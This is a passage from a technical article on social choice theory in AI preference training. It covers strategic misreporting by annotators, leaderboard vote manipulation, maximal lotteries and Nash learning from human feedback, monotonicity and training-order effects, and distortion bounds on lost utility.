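People can also change the winner under other rules by misreporting their rankings. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze elect A from the honest rankings, but C wins if 8 of the 16 people who rank BCA report CBA instead. Instant runoff also elects A from the honest rankings, but only 3 of the 16 need to switch for C to win, because B then has fewer first places than C and is eliminated first.

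The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, shows that this is unavoidable. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can get a result they prefer by misreporting their ranking. The theorem covers rules that accept any rankings and always name a single winner. If such a rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win under it, it's a dictatorship, in which one voter's favourite always wins. Like Arrow's theorem, it doesn't mean that a problem arises in every profile, so rules can still differ in how often groups can manipulate them.

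### How often groups can manipulate each rule

Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, compares rules by how well they resist manipulation by groups of voters. A profile is manipulable if some group could misreport its rankings and get a winner that everyone in the group prefers. In Durand's model, a share of the voters hold one common ranking and the rest rank the options at random. A large electorate is almost certainly manipulable when the common share is below the rule's threshold and almost certainly not when it is above, so a rule with a lower threshold is more resistant to manipulation.

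| Rule | 3 options | 5 options | 20 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minimax, ranked pairs, Schulze | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Kemeny, Baldwin | 14% | 20% | 24% |
| Black's method | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Borda | 25% | 50% | 86% |

The Borda threshold is (n − 2)/(n + 1) for n options, so it approaches 100% as the list grows. A longer list gives voters more options to place above a rival, and each one lowers the rival's score by a point. With 20 responses, the Borda count is safe only when more than 86% of annotators share a ranking.

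Durand checked the model against 11,215 profiles based on Netflix film ratings and 10,044 based on political elections. Manipulation was possible much less often in the election data, but the rules ranked in a similar order in both datasets, and that order mostly matched the model's predictions. On the Netflix data, groups could manipulate instant runoff in fewer than 12% of profiles, whatever the number of candidates.

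That seems to conflict with the 45-voter profile, where instant runoff is the easiest of these rules to manipulate. The results differ because that profile contains a cycle. Whichever response wins, a majority prefers another response and can always elect it under instant runoff by agreeing to rank it first. Instant runoff does well in Durand's data because one candidate is usually strong enough to prevent this, but a developer can't count on such a candidate when a prompt involves conflicting values. Durand's rates also measure how often manipulation is possible, assuming that a group knows how everyone else will vote and can coordinate.

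### What strategyproof training gives up

Misreporting is easier in pairwise comparisons than in a full ranking. An annotator who wants A to win can help it when comparing only B and C by choosing C, even if they prefer B. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) ask whether a training method could remove the incentive to do this. They assume that each annotator values responses by a weighted sum of features, and judge a method by the average reward annotators get from the trained model.

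An example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, restated with the features used earlier, has one labeler who cares only about detail and another who cares only about warmth. Response X has half a unit of each, and response Y has three-quarters of a unit of detail and no warmth. Honest reports give X a total value of 1 and Y a total of 0.75. If the first labeler claims to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, X's reported total falls to 0.5 and Y wins. The first labeler gains a quarter of a unit and the second loses half a unit. Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, one strategic labeler can make the result almost arbitrarily bad under an existing method that maximises average reward.

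A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting their preferences. A proof based on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that, with k labelers, any such method can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average reward, or about 2% for 45 labelers. Roughly, this is because the method may be a dictatorship, which can serve one labeler and nobody else. This is a worst case, and the loss would be small if labelers mostly agreed.

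Their compromise relies on medians. Suppose three labelers give warmth weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If the third claims a weight of 5, the average jumps from 0.53 to 1.9, but the median stays at 0.5. The method works as follows:

1. Fit a separate set of weights to each labeler's comparisons, with a margin of error around it.
2. For each feature, take the median of the labelers' weights. The margins of error leave a range of possible medians.
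3. Choose the model whose reward is highest under the least favourable medians in that range.

With d features and n comparisons from each labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), so quadrupling the comparisons halves it. The loss in average reward is at most on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n). The method avoids the 1/k result by assuming the model can adjust each feature independently.

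These guarantees are probably of little use for large reward models. With 4,000 features and 45 labelers, √(d/k) is about 9, too large to be informative, and few annotators make enough comparisons for a developer to fit 4,000 weights to each of them. The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as more labelers join. If 60% of people give a feature no weight and 40% give it a weight of 1, the median stays at 0 and the average at 0.4, however many people take part. Using the median to protect against exaggeration then also removes a sincere minority's influence on that feature.

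### Paid annotators and public votes

Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that annotators might misreport their preferences to promote narratives they favour, but their results are theoretical and don't measure whether this happens. Paid annotators seem fairly unlikely to vote strategically. An annotator who sees two responses at a time usually doesn't know what else is on the list or how others are voting, and has little to gain from any particular winner. Carelessness, or guessing what the employer wants to hear, is probably a bigger problem. The risk of strategic voting is higher when annotators care about the topic and each person's votes carry a lot of weight, as in a panel of 17 people ranking responses to a political question.

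Public participants can have much stronger motives to vote strategically, because leaderboard rankings affect companies' publicity, funding and revenue, and anyone can vote. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) simulated manipulation on more than 100,000 real votes from LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model. The simplest strategy is to vote for the favoured model whenever it appears, and otherwise for the weaker of the two models, which is the same trick as reporting ACB. Using this kind of manipulation on less than 2% of the votes was often enough to move a model up two or three places. With up to 10,000 votes, about a tenth of the data, some models rose 15 places.

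Duplicates and sampling also raised models' rankings. Adding ten copies of a well-chosen competitor lifted one model from 19th place to 4th, although most gains were between one and seven places. Users could also favour a model by writing prompts in a language it handles well. Combining all these methods moved a model up by as many as 45 places.

LMArena hides the models' names, but this offers limited protection. Fleisig and colleagues identified open-weight models with more than 80% precision by checking which model gave the response the highest probability. A determined group could do the same, though these results don't show that anyone has.

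Small manipulations can matter because the top models are so closely matched. Hays and colleagues note that the first-ranked model on the same leaderboard, now called Arena, beat the 20th only 58% of the time. To discourage clones, they propose asking each company to rank its own models. When the votes contradict that ranking, the leaderboard would give all the models involved the lowest score among them, so a copy that scored well by chance would gain almost nothing.

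A developer who invites the public to shape a model's behaviour should expect organised groups to take part, particularly on political questions. Limiting each person to one ballot and choosing at random which responses they see would make coordination harder. The developer can also calculate the smallest number of voters who could get a winner they prefer by misreporting their preferences, and publish that number with the result. For the 45-voter profile, that number is 4 under the Borda count, 8 under ranked pairs and 3 under instant runoff.

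## Training towards a lottery over responses

Each response in the 45-voter profile loses a majority vote to one of the others. But a language model samples its answers, so a developer can train it to give each response with a certain probability instead of always giving the same one. A maximal lottery is a probability distribution over the responses, calculated from the pairwise margins, that no other distribution beats in expected margin.

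To compare lotteries p and q, draw one response from each and look up the margin between the two. On average, p leads by

sum over all x and y of p(x) × q(y) × margin(x, y).

The lottery p is maximal if this number is at least zero for every lottery q. Checking p against each single response is enough, because every other lottery is a mixture of single responses.

### Solving the 45-voter profile

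Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. The lottery's expected margins are:

- 9c − 13b against A
- 13a − 23c against B
- 23b − 9a against C

In a three-way cycle all three must be zero, so each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

| Response | Margin between the other two | Probability | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 23 (B over C) | 23/45 = 51.1% | 47 |
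| B | 9 (C over A) | 9/45 = 20.0% | 50 |
| C | 13 (A over B) | 13/45 = 28.9% | 38 |

The lottery gives the Borda winner the lowest probability and the response with the lowest Borda score the second highest. B's big win over C raises B's Borda score, but in the lottery it raises A's probability, because C is the only response that beats A and B's win makes C a risky choice.

The lottery exactly ties with each of the three responses in expected margin. Its advantage is that nothing beats it, whereas each single response loses to one of the others.

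John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that a maximal lottery always exists, because a table of margins is the payoff table of a two-player zero-sum game. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026), in 1965 Kreweras proposed a version that uses only who wins each contest, and in 1984 Fishburn proposed the version that uses margins. Kreweras's version gives A, B and C a probability of one third each. A developer who replaces the votes with majority labels before training discards the margins, and is therefore aiming at Kreweras's lottery rather than Fishburn's.

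### What the axioms establish

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) proved in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* that maximal lotteries are the only rule to satisfy two conditions, given some technical requirements such as continuity. The first, population-consistency, requires that if two groups would each choose the same lottery, the combined group chooses it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because margins add when groups merge, so if no response has a positive expected margin over the lottery in either group, none has one in the combined group.

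The second condition, composition-consistency, requires that adding a clone of an option leave the probabilities of all the other options unchanged. The option and its clone must split the option's original probability in the proportions the rule would give them if they were the only options.

No rule that picks winners without probabilities satisfies both conditions. Brandl and colleagues offer their theorem as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet. Population-consistency is closely related to the property that characterises the Borda count, and a maximal lottery picks a Condorcet winner with 100% probability if there is one. Their proof described electorates by the fraction of voters holding each ranking. Brandl and Brandt extended it to finite numbers of voters and noted that there is always exactly one maximal lottery when the number of voters is odd.

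Population-consistency is a weaker guarantee than it sounds, because it applies only when both groups choose exactly the same lottery. In the earlier example, a second contractor supplies 21 more rankings, 11 ACB and 10 CBA. A has a 51% chance under the first batch's lottery and a 100% chance under the second's. In the pooled data, A beats B by 14, B beats C by 2 and C beats A by 8, so A's chance falls to 2/24, or about 8%. A developer would find this just as hard to explain to the two groups as the switch to C under ranked pairs.

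Giving a Condorcet winner all the probability also has a drawback. Among Condorcet's 81 voters, A beats B by 41 to 40 and gets all the probability. If one person who ranks them ABC switched to BAC, B would get it all instead. A maximal lottery therefore does not divide answers in proportion to opinion. Random dictatorship, which picks one voter at random and uses their favourite, comes much closer. It would give A, B and C 38%, 48% and 14% of the answers for the 81 voters, and 40%, 36% and 24% for the 45-voter profile. It satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency.

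### Exact and near clones

In the 45-voter profile, adding a paraphrase of A that everyone ranked just below A changed the Borda winner from B to A. In the maximal lottery, A still has a probability of 51.1%, the paraphrase has zero, and the other probabilities stay the same. If 23 voters preferred the paraphrase to A and 22 preferred A, the paraphrase would receive the whole 51.1% instead of A, but the probabilities of B and C would still not change.

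These guarantees cover exact clones, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near clones can affect the lottery however close they are to the original. Suppose someone adds a paraphrase of B to Condorcet's example, and 80 of the 81 voters rank it next to B. The remaining voter ranks the paraphrase above A and A above B, so the paraphrase beats A by 41 to 40. If it also beats B and C, it is the Condorcet winner, and one voter's reaction to its wording has moved all the probability from A to the paraphrase of B.

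### Nash learning from human feedback

A developer can't list every possible response and solve the equations. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF; Munos et al., 2023) instead trains a model towards the same solution by treating whole language models as the players. Each player generates a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers its response. Training aims for an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing its behaviour. Maura-Rivero and colleagues proved that without a penalty the equilibrium is the maximal lottery, provided that indifferent people choose at random.

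NLHF replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. Its estimates can form a cycle, which a single score per response can't represent. This takes more computation, since ranking 20 responses requires 190 comparisons instead of 20 scores.

In practice NLHF also penalises departures from the reference model. Write τ for the strength of the penalty and m(y) for the expected margin of response y, as a share of the voters, against a response drawn from the trained model itself. At the equilibrium, as Holliday and colleagues show, p(y) is proportional to

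q(y) × e^(m(y)/(2τ)).

This looks like the formula for RLHF, with m(y)/2 in place of the reward. In RLHF the reward is fixed, but here m(y) depends on p, so a response's value changes as the model's behaviour changes. If the reference model gives all three responses equally often, the 45-voter profile leads to these probabilities:

| Penalty τ | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 34.4% | 31.6% |
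| 0.125 | 42.0% | 34.2% | 23.8% |
| 0.01 | 51.6% | 21.3% | 27.1% |
| Approaching 0 | 51.1% | 20.0% | 28.9% |

With a strong penalty, the trained model stays close to the reference model, so each response is compared with an even mix of the others and the responses are ranked in Borda order. With a weak penalty, the probabilities approach the maximal lottery. The same votes and method can therefore put B first or last, depending on the strength of the penalty, which developers usually choose for stability.

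The penalty also keeps a narrow winner from getting all the probability. For Condorcet's 81 voters, with τ = 0.01 and a reference model that gives the candidates equal probability, A gets about 65% and B 35%, instead of 100% and 0%. But if the reference model strongly favors one response, the penalty can override a majority. Suppose a prompt has two candidate responses, and the reference model is 10^14 times less likely to give one than the other, a gap of the size that occurs in the CoVal data. With τ = 0.01, the less likely response needs about 82% of the vote to become as probable as the other.

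### Learning by self-play

Developers approach the equilibrium by having the model compete against itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe an algorithm of this kind that Swamy and colleagues published in 2024:

1. The model generates several responses to a prompt.
2. The preference model compares every pair. Each response's reward is its average chance of beating the others.
3. A reinforcement-learning step makes the responses with higher rewards more likely.
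4. The updated model generates new responses, and the process repeats.

The reward in step 2 is a Borda score, but the opponents are the model's own current responses, so the scores change as the model changes. If the model gives B too often, A starts to earn higher rewards because it beats B. When A becomes too common, C starts to earn higher rewards because it beats A.

### Experiments from 2023 to 2026

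The first experiments, now mainly of historical interest, were on text summarisation. Munos and colleagues used people's comparisons of summaries to train a preference model, which predicted the choices in the test set with about 78% accuracy at best, against 76% for a reward model of the same size. A preference model reads both responses together, which could explain the two-point gap even if the data contained no cycles. According to Maura-Rivero and colleagues, PaLM 2, a Google language model of the time, also rated the NLHF model's summaries above those of an RLHF baseline. People's values seldom conflict over what makes a good summary, so this was a weak test of a method for handling conflict.

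Maura-Rivero and colleagues (2025) tested conflicting preferences directly in a very small setting. They trained copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, to name a favourite colour, using 2,048 comparisons simulated from populations with known rankings. One copy learned through RLHF and another through self-play.

| Population | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Five voters, with blue as Condorcet winner and red as Borda winner | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
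| The same voters, without green | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three voters in an even cycle | Green every time | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two rows confirm the theory in a case with a Condorcet winner. The third is weaker evidence because the correct answer was equal shares, and two of the training measures also push the model towards equal shares. The researchers filled 10% of each batch with colours drawn evenly at random and added a bonus for varied answers. Testing a population like the 45 voters, whose lottery is 51%, 20% and 29%, would show whether the model learns the lottery or just spreads its answers. The researchers also gave the self-play model the exact vote shares from the data, so the experiment didn't test whether a learned preference model would be accurate enough.

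*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) models cycles explicitly. It computes the preference for one response over another as a difference in scores plus a circular term, much like the earlier split of the margins. The score is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward. For the circular term, the model places each response at a point on a circle, or on a sphere with more dimensions, and a response beats those that lie within half a turn in one direction. The older General Preference Model uses only the circular term. In two dimensions, it can't represent a response that beats every member of a cycle, because the members of a cycle never all fit within the same half-circle. Adding a score solves this, because a large enough difference in scores outweighs any circular term.

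To test the design, Huang and colleagues built data with four responses per prompt, three in a cycle and one that beat the other three. Accuracy rose from 50% to 75% as the models learned to identify the best response, then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. The combined model learned faster than the General Preference Model and ended up more accurate.

The gains on ordinary benchmarks were smaller. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model picks the designated best response, the combined model averaged 57.6% with Gemma 2B, against 55.9% for a Bradley–Terry reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 71.0% and 70.1%. Huang and colleagues highlight the category in which several answers are equally good, where the combined model scored 74.5% with Llama against 73.5% for Bradley–Terry. All the scores in that category are multiples of 1/102, so this difference is one test item.

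Language models trained with the combined model improved more, winning 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, compared with 40.9% for self-play with a Bradley–Terry model. But it's doubtful that cycles explain the difference, because the better model learned mostly from scores. Over three rounds of training, the weight of the circular part was 0, 0.29 and 0.42, while the weight of the score part fell from 2 to 1.58. The benchmark also measures only which answers one judge preferred, not whether the model handled conflicting values well.

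### When more support lowers a response's share

Unlike DPO, maximal lotteries violate monotonicity, so moving a response up in a ranking can lower its probability. If two voters with opposite rankings, BAC and CAB, join the 45, they cancel out in every contest and the lottery stays the same. If the BAC voter then switches to ABC, A's margin over B rises from 13 to 15, and the other two margins don't change.

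| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 23/45 = 51.1% | 9/45 = 20.0% | 13/45 = 28.9% |
| After the switch | 23/47 = 48.9% | 9/47 = 19.1% | 15/47 = 31.9% |

A's stronger win over B makes C more valuable, because C beats A, so the voter has made their least favorite response more likely. Someone whose honest ranking is ABC would therefore do better to report BAC. Brandl and colleagues cite a consequence of a 1977 theorem by Gibbard that limits how far any lottery rule can avoid this incentive to misreport. Random dictatorships are the only lottery rules that are strategyproof and never choose an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it.

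A strong enough penalty restores monotonicity. Moving a response up directly raises its probability, but it also changes the opponents, which can lower that probability. The penalty limits how much the opponents change. Holliday and colleagues proved that NLHF is always monotonic if τ is at least 1/8 and everyone submits a ranking, with or without ties. If people's comparisons can be incomplete or circular, τ must be at least 3/8. Below each threshold, some profile violates monotonicity.

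Munos and colleagues tried values of τ between 0.005 and 0.02 and reported results for 0.008, about one-sixteenth of the lower threshold. Raising τ to 1/8 would defeat much of the purpose of NLHF. In the 45-voter profile with an even reference model, τ = 1/8 gives B a probability of 34%, whereas the maximal lottery gives it 20%.

On the CoVal data, Holliday and colleagues again looked at profiles that are sensitive to one voter. About 5% of them violated monotonicity with τ = 0.01, and none did with τ = 0.1. Failures when voters join or leave were more common, affecting up to about 18% of sensitive profiles, and unlike monotonicity failures, they remain possible at any τ. The median change was roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for both kinds of failure, but some changes were much larger. In one profile with an even reference model, moving a response up in one person's ranking cut its probability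 from 73% to 53%. In another, adding a person who ranked a response first cut that response's probability from 23% to 4%.

Holliday and colleagues argue that the conditions in Brandl and colleagues' theorem are not clearly more compelling than monotonicity, so the theorem can't settle the choice of method. They don't conclude that developers should reject NLHF. Their argument seems right, particularly since population-consistency applies so rarely. The guarantee about clones is the stronger reason to use a lottery for generated text.

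### The order of training stages

Developers often train in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Under DPO, the order of two batches of votes makes no difference, because each batch multiplies a response's probability by a factor that depends only on that batch. Under NLHF, the factor also depends on the model's current behavior, and Holliday and colleagues proved that the order can matter at any τ.

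The 45-voter profile shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the 18 people who rank ABC form one batch and the other 27 form another. With τ = 0.01 and an even reference model, the results are:

| Training | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 45 together | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| The 18 first, then the 27 | 50% | almost 0% | 50% |
| The 27 first, then the 18 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% |

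In the second row, a majority of the 27 prefer B to each of the others, but the first stage has already made B so rare that it never recovers.

Holliday and colleagues also calculated what the NLHF formula gives for CoVal profiles when the votes arrive in two batches, in either order. They skipped profiles with more than 12 different rankings and always kept people with the same ranking in one batch, so they may have missed some cases. With τ = 0.01, about 18% to 21% of all profiles, depending on the reference model, could be split so that the order changed the result by at least one percentage point. In at least half of those profiles, the order could move 35 or more percentage points of probability from some responses to others. In one case with Mistral Nemo as the reference model, reversing the order changed which response was practically certain. Order effects were also frequent, and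 sometimes very large, when the researchers trained actual models. NLHF users should therefore pool the votes on a prompt before training, or at least report the order of the stages.

### Whether the mixture survives training

Self-play can have the right target and still not reach it. In a typical update, the model multiplies each response's probability by e^(ηu), where u is the response's win rate against the current model and η is the step size, and then rescales. If the maximal lottery includes every response, such an update never brings the model closer to the lottery. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the lottery and the model changes by

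log(average of e^(ηu) under the model) − η/2.

The average of u is one-half because the model is playing itself, and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average, so the change is never negative. The model circles the lottery and drifts away from it, until it gives one response nearly every time before moving on to the next.

In theory, averaging deals with this. Huang and colleagues' convergence guarantee covers the average of all the versions produced during training. That average's distance from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to 1/√T after T rounds. The guarantee doesn't apply if a developer releases only the last version. With small enough steps, penalising departures from the reference model can make the last version converge, but to the equilibrium of the penalised game, not to the maximal lottery.

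Rare responses cause a different problem. When Holliday and colleagues trained models on CoVal profiles with an NLHF algorithm, the results mostly agreed with the formula, with some extreme exceptions. In several cases, the formula made a popular response almost certain although the reference model almost never gave it, but the trained model favoured a response that had been more common at the start. Changing the training settings didn't help. This is probably because self-play can reward only responses that the model generates, and a response with a probability of 1 in 10^14 will almost certainly never come up.

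The mixture can also disappear after training. Many applications run models at a low temperature, which favours the most probable words, and this can make a response with a 51% share the only one users see. The simplest check is to give the trained model the same prompt several hundred times under the settings users will have, group the answers by what they recommend, and compare each group's share with its probability in the lottery.

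### Whether users would accept a random answer

Brandl and colleagues argue that whether people accept a lottery depends largely on how random it is and how often the group repeats the decision. They expect strong resistance to lotteries in a presidential election, but much less when coworkers choose a place for lunch every day or an online radio station picks the next song. Maximal lotteries often involve little randomness. They are random only when there is no Condorcet winner, and in simulations with up to 30 options they included fewer than four options on average.

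A chatbot seems to fit the second condition well from the developer's point of view, since it may answer similar questions thousands of times a day. But a user who asks whether to leave a steady job may ask only once, and will get a short verdict, a long survey or a request for more detail depending on chance, even though the shares of these responses even out across all users.

How much this matters depends on what the responses disagree about. Few people would object to a model that varies its tone or examples, and models already do. Telling two people in the same situation opposite things about a medical treatment because the annotators' majorities formed a cycle is harder to defend. If the question has a right answer, randomising guarantees that some users get a wrong one. The case for a lottery is strongest when several responses are acceptable and picking one for everybody would be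 arbitrary. Even then, users who compare answers will find contradictions, and a developer should be ready to explain them.

### Lotteries for ranking AI models

Randomness is less of a problem when the options are AI models on a leaderboard, because nobody has to draw from the lottery. The models with a positive probability form a top tier. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recommends this top tier over a Bradley–Terry ranking, partly because companies can't change the result by entering inferior variants of their own models.

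Khalaf and colleagues also show that the top tier can depend heavily on who votes. In their example, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, each by a margin of 60 percentage points. Spanish-speaking users agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1 by the same margin, so their preferences form a cycle. If 49% of the votes come from English speakers, the maximal lottery gives models 1 and 3 a probability of about 49.5% each, but if 51% do, it gives model 1 a probability of 100%.

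Their remedy, the robust lottery, maximises the worst expected margin over a range of possible populations. On votes from LMArena, grouped by the language of the prompt, the ordinary maximal lottery put all its probability on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery spread its probability over that model, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4, and its lowest win rate in any language group was higher than the ordinary lottery's. In *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning*, Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) instead learn a separate lottery for each context, such as a type of task or group of users. This suits a service that has to decide which model should answer each prompt. It also avoids pooling English and Spanish speakers, as long as the service knows which group a user belongs to and has enough votes from each group.

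## Measuring what is lost when strength of preference is unseen

Maximal lotteries use the margin of each majority, which depends on how many people prefer each response but not on how strongly they prefer it. Someone who barely prefers a response adds as much to its margin as someone whose income depends on the answer. To measure the resulting loss, we can assume that each person has a utility for each response, a number for how much they value it, and judge a method by the average utility it produces.

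### The Pell Grant example

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a chatbot to help high school students with college admissions. It asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else. The example has no numbers, so here are some hypothetical utilities on a scale from 0 to 1:

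| Students | Share | Answer with grant information | Answer without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-income | 80% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Low-income | 20% | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Average | | 0.58 | 0.50 |

The answer that mentions the grant has the higher average utility, but if every student chooses the answer they prefer, it loses 80% to 20%. The reward model then scores it 1.39 lower than the other answer. With β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives both answers equally often, the trained chatbot mentions the grant about once in a million answers.

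Changing the voting rule wouldn't help, because with only two options the Borda count, every majority rule and the maximal lottery all pick the majority's choice.

More data would not help either. Suppose the low-income students cared much less, and valued including the information at 0.6 and leaving it out at 0.5. The votes would still split 80% to 20%, but leaving it out would now be better on average, by 0.58 to 0.52. Both populations produce the same comparisons, so no method using only these comparisons can pick the better answer in both. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that for any method that turns unlimited comparisons into a fixed set of scores, there is some population whose average utilities it ranks wrongly.

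The problem can arise even when people don't disagree. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) treat questions as the voters and a model's ways of answering them as the candidates. Suppose a careful approach is worth 0.9 on every question, while a quick one is worth 1 on two-thirds of questions and 0 on the rest. The quick approach wins two-thirds of the comparisons but averages only 0.67. If the model can't tell in advance which questions need care, comparisons favour the worse approach. They prove that, even with unlimited error-free comparisons, the best achievable utility can exceed what training delivers by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of approaches. They suggest this is one reason RLHF discourages backtracking, in which a model returns to an earlier step to check or correct it.

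### How the Borda count compresses strong preferences

The Borda count reflects some strength of preference through the number of places between two responses, although that number depends on what else is on the list. If each low-income student ranked four other responses between the two answers, and the higher-income students ranked the two next to each other, the answer with the grant information would win. It would lead by five places among 20% of students and trail by one place among the other 80%.

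Siththaranjan and colleagues express the relationship as an identity. When every response is equally likely to be the opponent,

Borda score of y = average over people of F(u(y)),

where u(y) is a person's utility for y, and F(u(y)) is the share of the listed responses that this person values less than y, with ties counting half. Average utility is the same formula without F. The Borda count therefore replaces each person's utility with a percentile among their own utilities.

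Suppose one person's utilities follow a bell curve. A response one standard deviation above their average beats 84% of the list, one at two standard deviations beats 98%, and one at three beats 99.9%. Moving from the average to one standard deviation above it adds 34 percentage points to a response's score from this person, while moving from two to three adds only 2. So very strong likes and dislikes count for little more than fairly strong ones.

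Following the majority on every pair doesn't always have the same flaw. In the earlier three-colour example, suppose the three people who rank blue first value blue at 1, red at 0.5 and green at 0, and the other two value red at 0.6, green at 0.55 and blue at 0.5. Blue then has the highest average utility, at 0.80, followed by red at 0.54 and green at 0.22. The majority on each pair agrees with this order, but red wins the Borda count.

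The Borda order matches average utility when the differences between people behave like the independent noise described earlier. Differences in values are unlikely to behave this way, because a student who needs the grant information more than average will also be more disappointed than average by an answer without it.

### Noisy choices carry some information

So far each person has always chosen the response they value more. Real choices are less predictable when two responses are close in value, and this leaves a trace of intensity in the votes. Suppose each person chooses y over z with probability

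1 / (1 + e^−η(u(y) − u(z))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model applied to one person at a time, and η measures how sharply choices respond to differences in utility. For the students above, the result depends on η:

| Sharpness η | Share choosing the answer with grant information |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% |
| 2 | 52.7% |
| 5 | 49.8% |
| 10 | 41.5% |
| 20 | 29.5% |

With a small η, the logistic curve is almost a straight line over the range of utilities. The vote share is then about 1/2 plus η/4 times the gap in average utility, so the better answer wins. With a large η, the curve flattens where preferences are strong. The low-income students already choose the information nearly every time, so caring more could add almost no votes, while the higher-income students' mild preference affects the vote more as η grows.

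*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example in which 70% of people gain 1 unit from an option and 30% lose M units, with η = 1. More than 51% of choices favour the option however large M is, so the reward model scores it higher than the alternative, even though the average loss grows without limit as M increases.

They also work out how much each person's views count in a reward model that scores responses by a weighted sum of features. If the differences between the compared responses are normally distributed, the fitted weights point in the same direction as a weighted average of people's own weights. Each person's influence on that average is proportional to their mean value of p(1 − p), where p is their probability of choosing the first response. This mean is 0.25 for someone who is torn on every pair, and less than a fifth of that for someone who is 95%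 sure on every pair.

### Distortion

Average utility can't be recovered exactly from such votes, but a method might still come close. Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the highest possible average utility and the average utility a method achieves. In the student example the ratio is 0.58/0.50, or 1.16. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, looked for the largest ratio over all populations. They assumed that utilities lie between 0 and 1, that everyone has the same η, and that comparisons are unlimited.

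Without a penalty for leaving the reference model, they found that maximal lotteries, the target of NLHF, have a distortion of exactly

(η/2) × (1 + e^−η)/(1 − e^−η),

which is close to η/2 once η is large. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee anything better when there are many responses.

The proof compares two slopes. A tiny difference in utility moves a person's vote share by η/4 per unit. A difference of a full unit moves it by only k = 1/(1 + e^−η) − 1/2, because the curve has flattened. Write U(x) for the average utility of x. Gölz and colleagues show that, for any two responses,

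share preferring x to y − 1/2 ≤ (η/4) × U(x) − k × U(y).

Let x be drawn from the maximal lottery, and let y be the response with the highest average utility. The lottery doesn't lose to any response on average, so the left-hand side is at least zero. Therefore U(y)/U(lottery) is at most (η/4)/k, which is the formula above.

The Borda winner only has to do well against an average opponent, and may never be compared directly with the best response. The proof for the Borda count therefore compares both the winner and the best response with that average opponent, so the flattened curve weakens the bound twice. Gölz and colleagues obtained an upper limit on the distortion of order η², while their worst example for a large η had a distortion of about η.

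In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) closed most of this gap by proving that the Borda count and Copeland's rule have distortion of at most about η, twice that of maximal lotteries. For the Borda count, this bound is tighter than the older squared one only when η is above roughly 3.8, so the table uses the lower of the two.

| Sharpness η | Chance of choosing a response that is better by 0.1 | Maximal lottery | Borda, at most | Copeland, at most |
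|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 5 | 62% | 2.53 | 5.07 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 73% | 5.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 88% | 10.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |

Alipour and Goyal also show that Copeland's worst-case distortion approaches η. Since majority labels turn reward training into Copeland's rule, worst-case average utility gives a developer little reason to prefer either majority labels or individual votes, at least when choices are sharp. It does count against some simpler rules. Plurality voting's distortion can grow exponentially with η, up to a limit set by the number of responses, and random dictatorship's distortion grows with the number of responses. Randomising has a modest advantage in the worst case, because any rule that always names one winner and uses only the majorities, or margins rounded to a fixed precision, has a distortion of at least about 5η/8 for large η, while the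 lottery achieves η/2.

These ratios can make the loss seem larger than it is. Gölz and colleagues prove their lower limit with a population in which a small minority loves one response and everyone else slightly prefers the others. With η = 5, suppose 2.5% of people value response X at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value X at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Comparisons between any two responses then split about evenly, so a method can only guess which response is X. The average value of X is 2.5 times that of the others, but the difference is only 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.025 versus 0.010). Moving the zero point down by half a unit would leave this difference unchanged but reduce the ratio to 1.03.

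A developer can't infer η from the comparisons either, because halving everyone's utilities and doubling η leaves every choice probability unchanged. The bounds are therefore better for comparing methods than for estimating how much a particular model has lost.

### What the reference model adds

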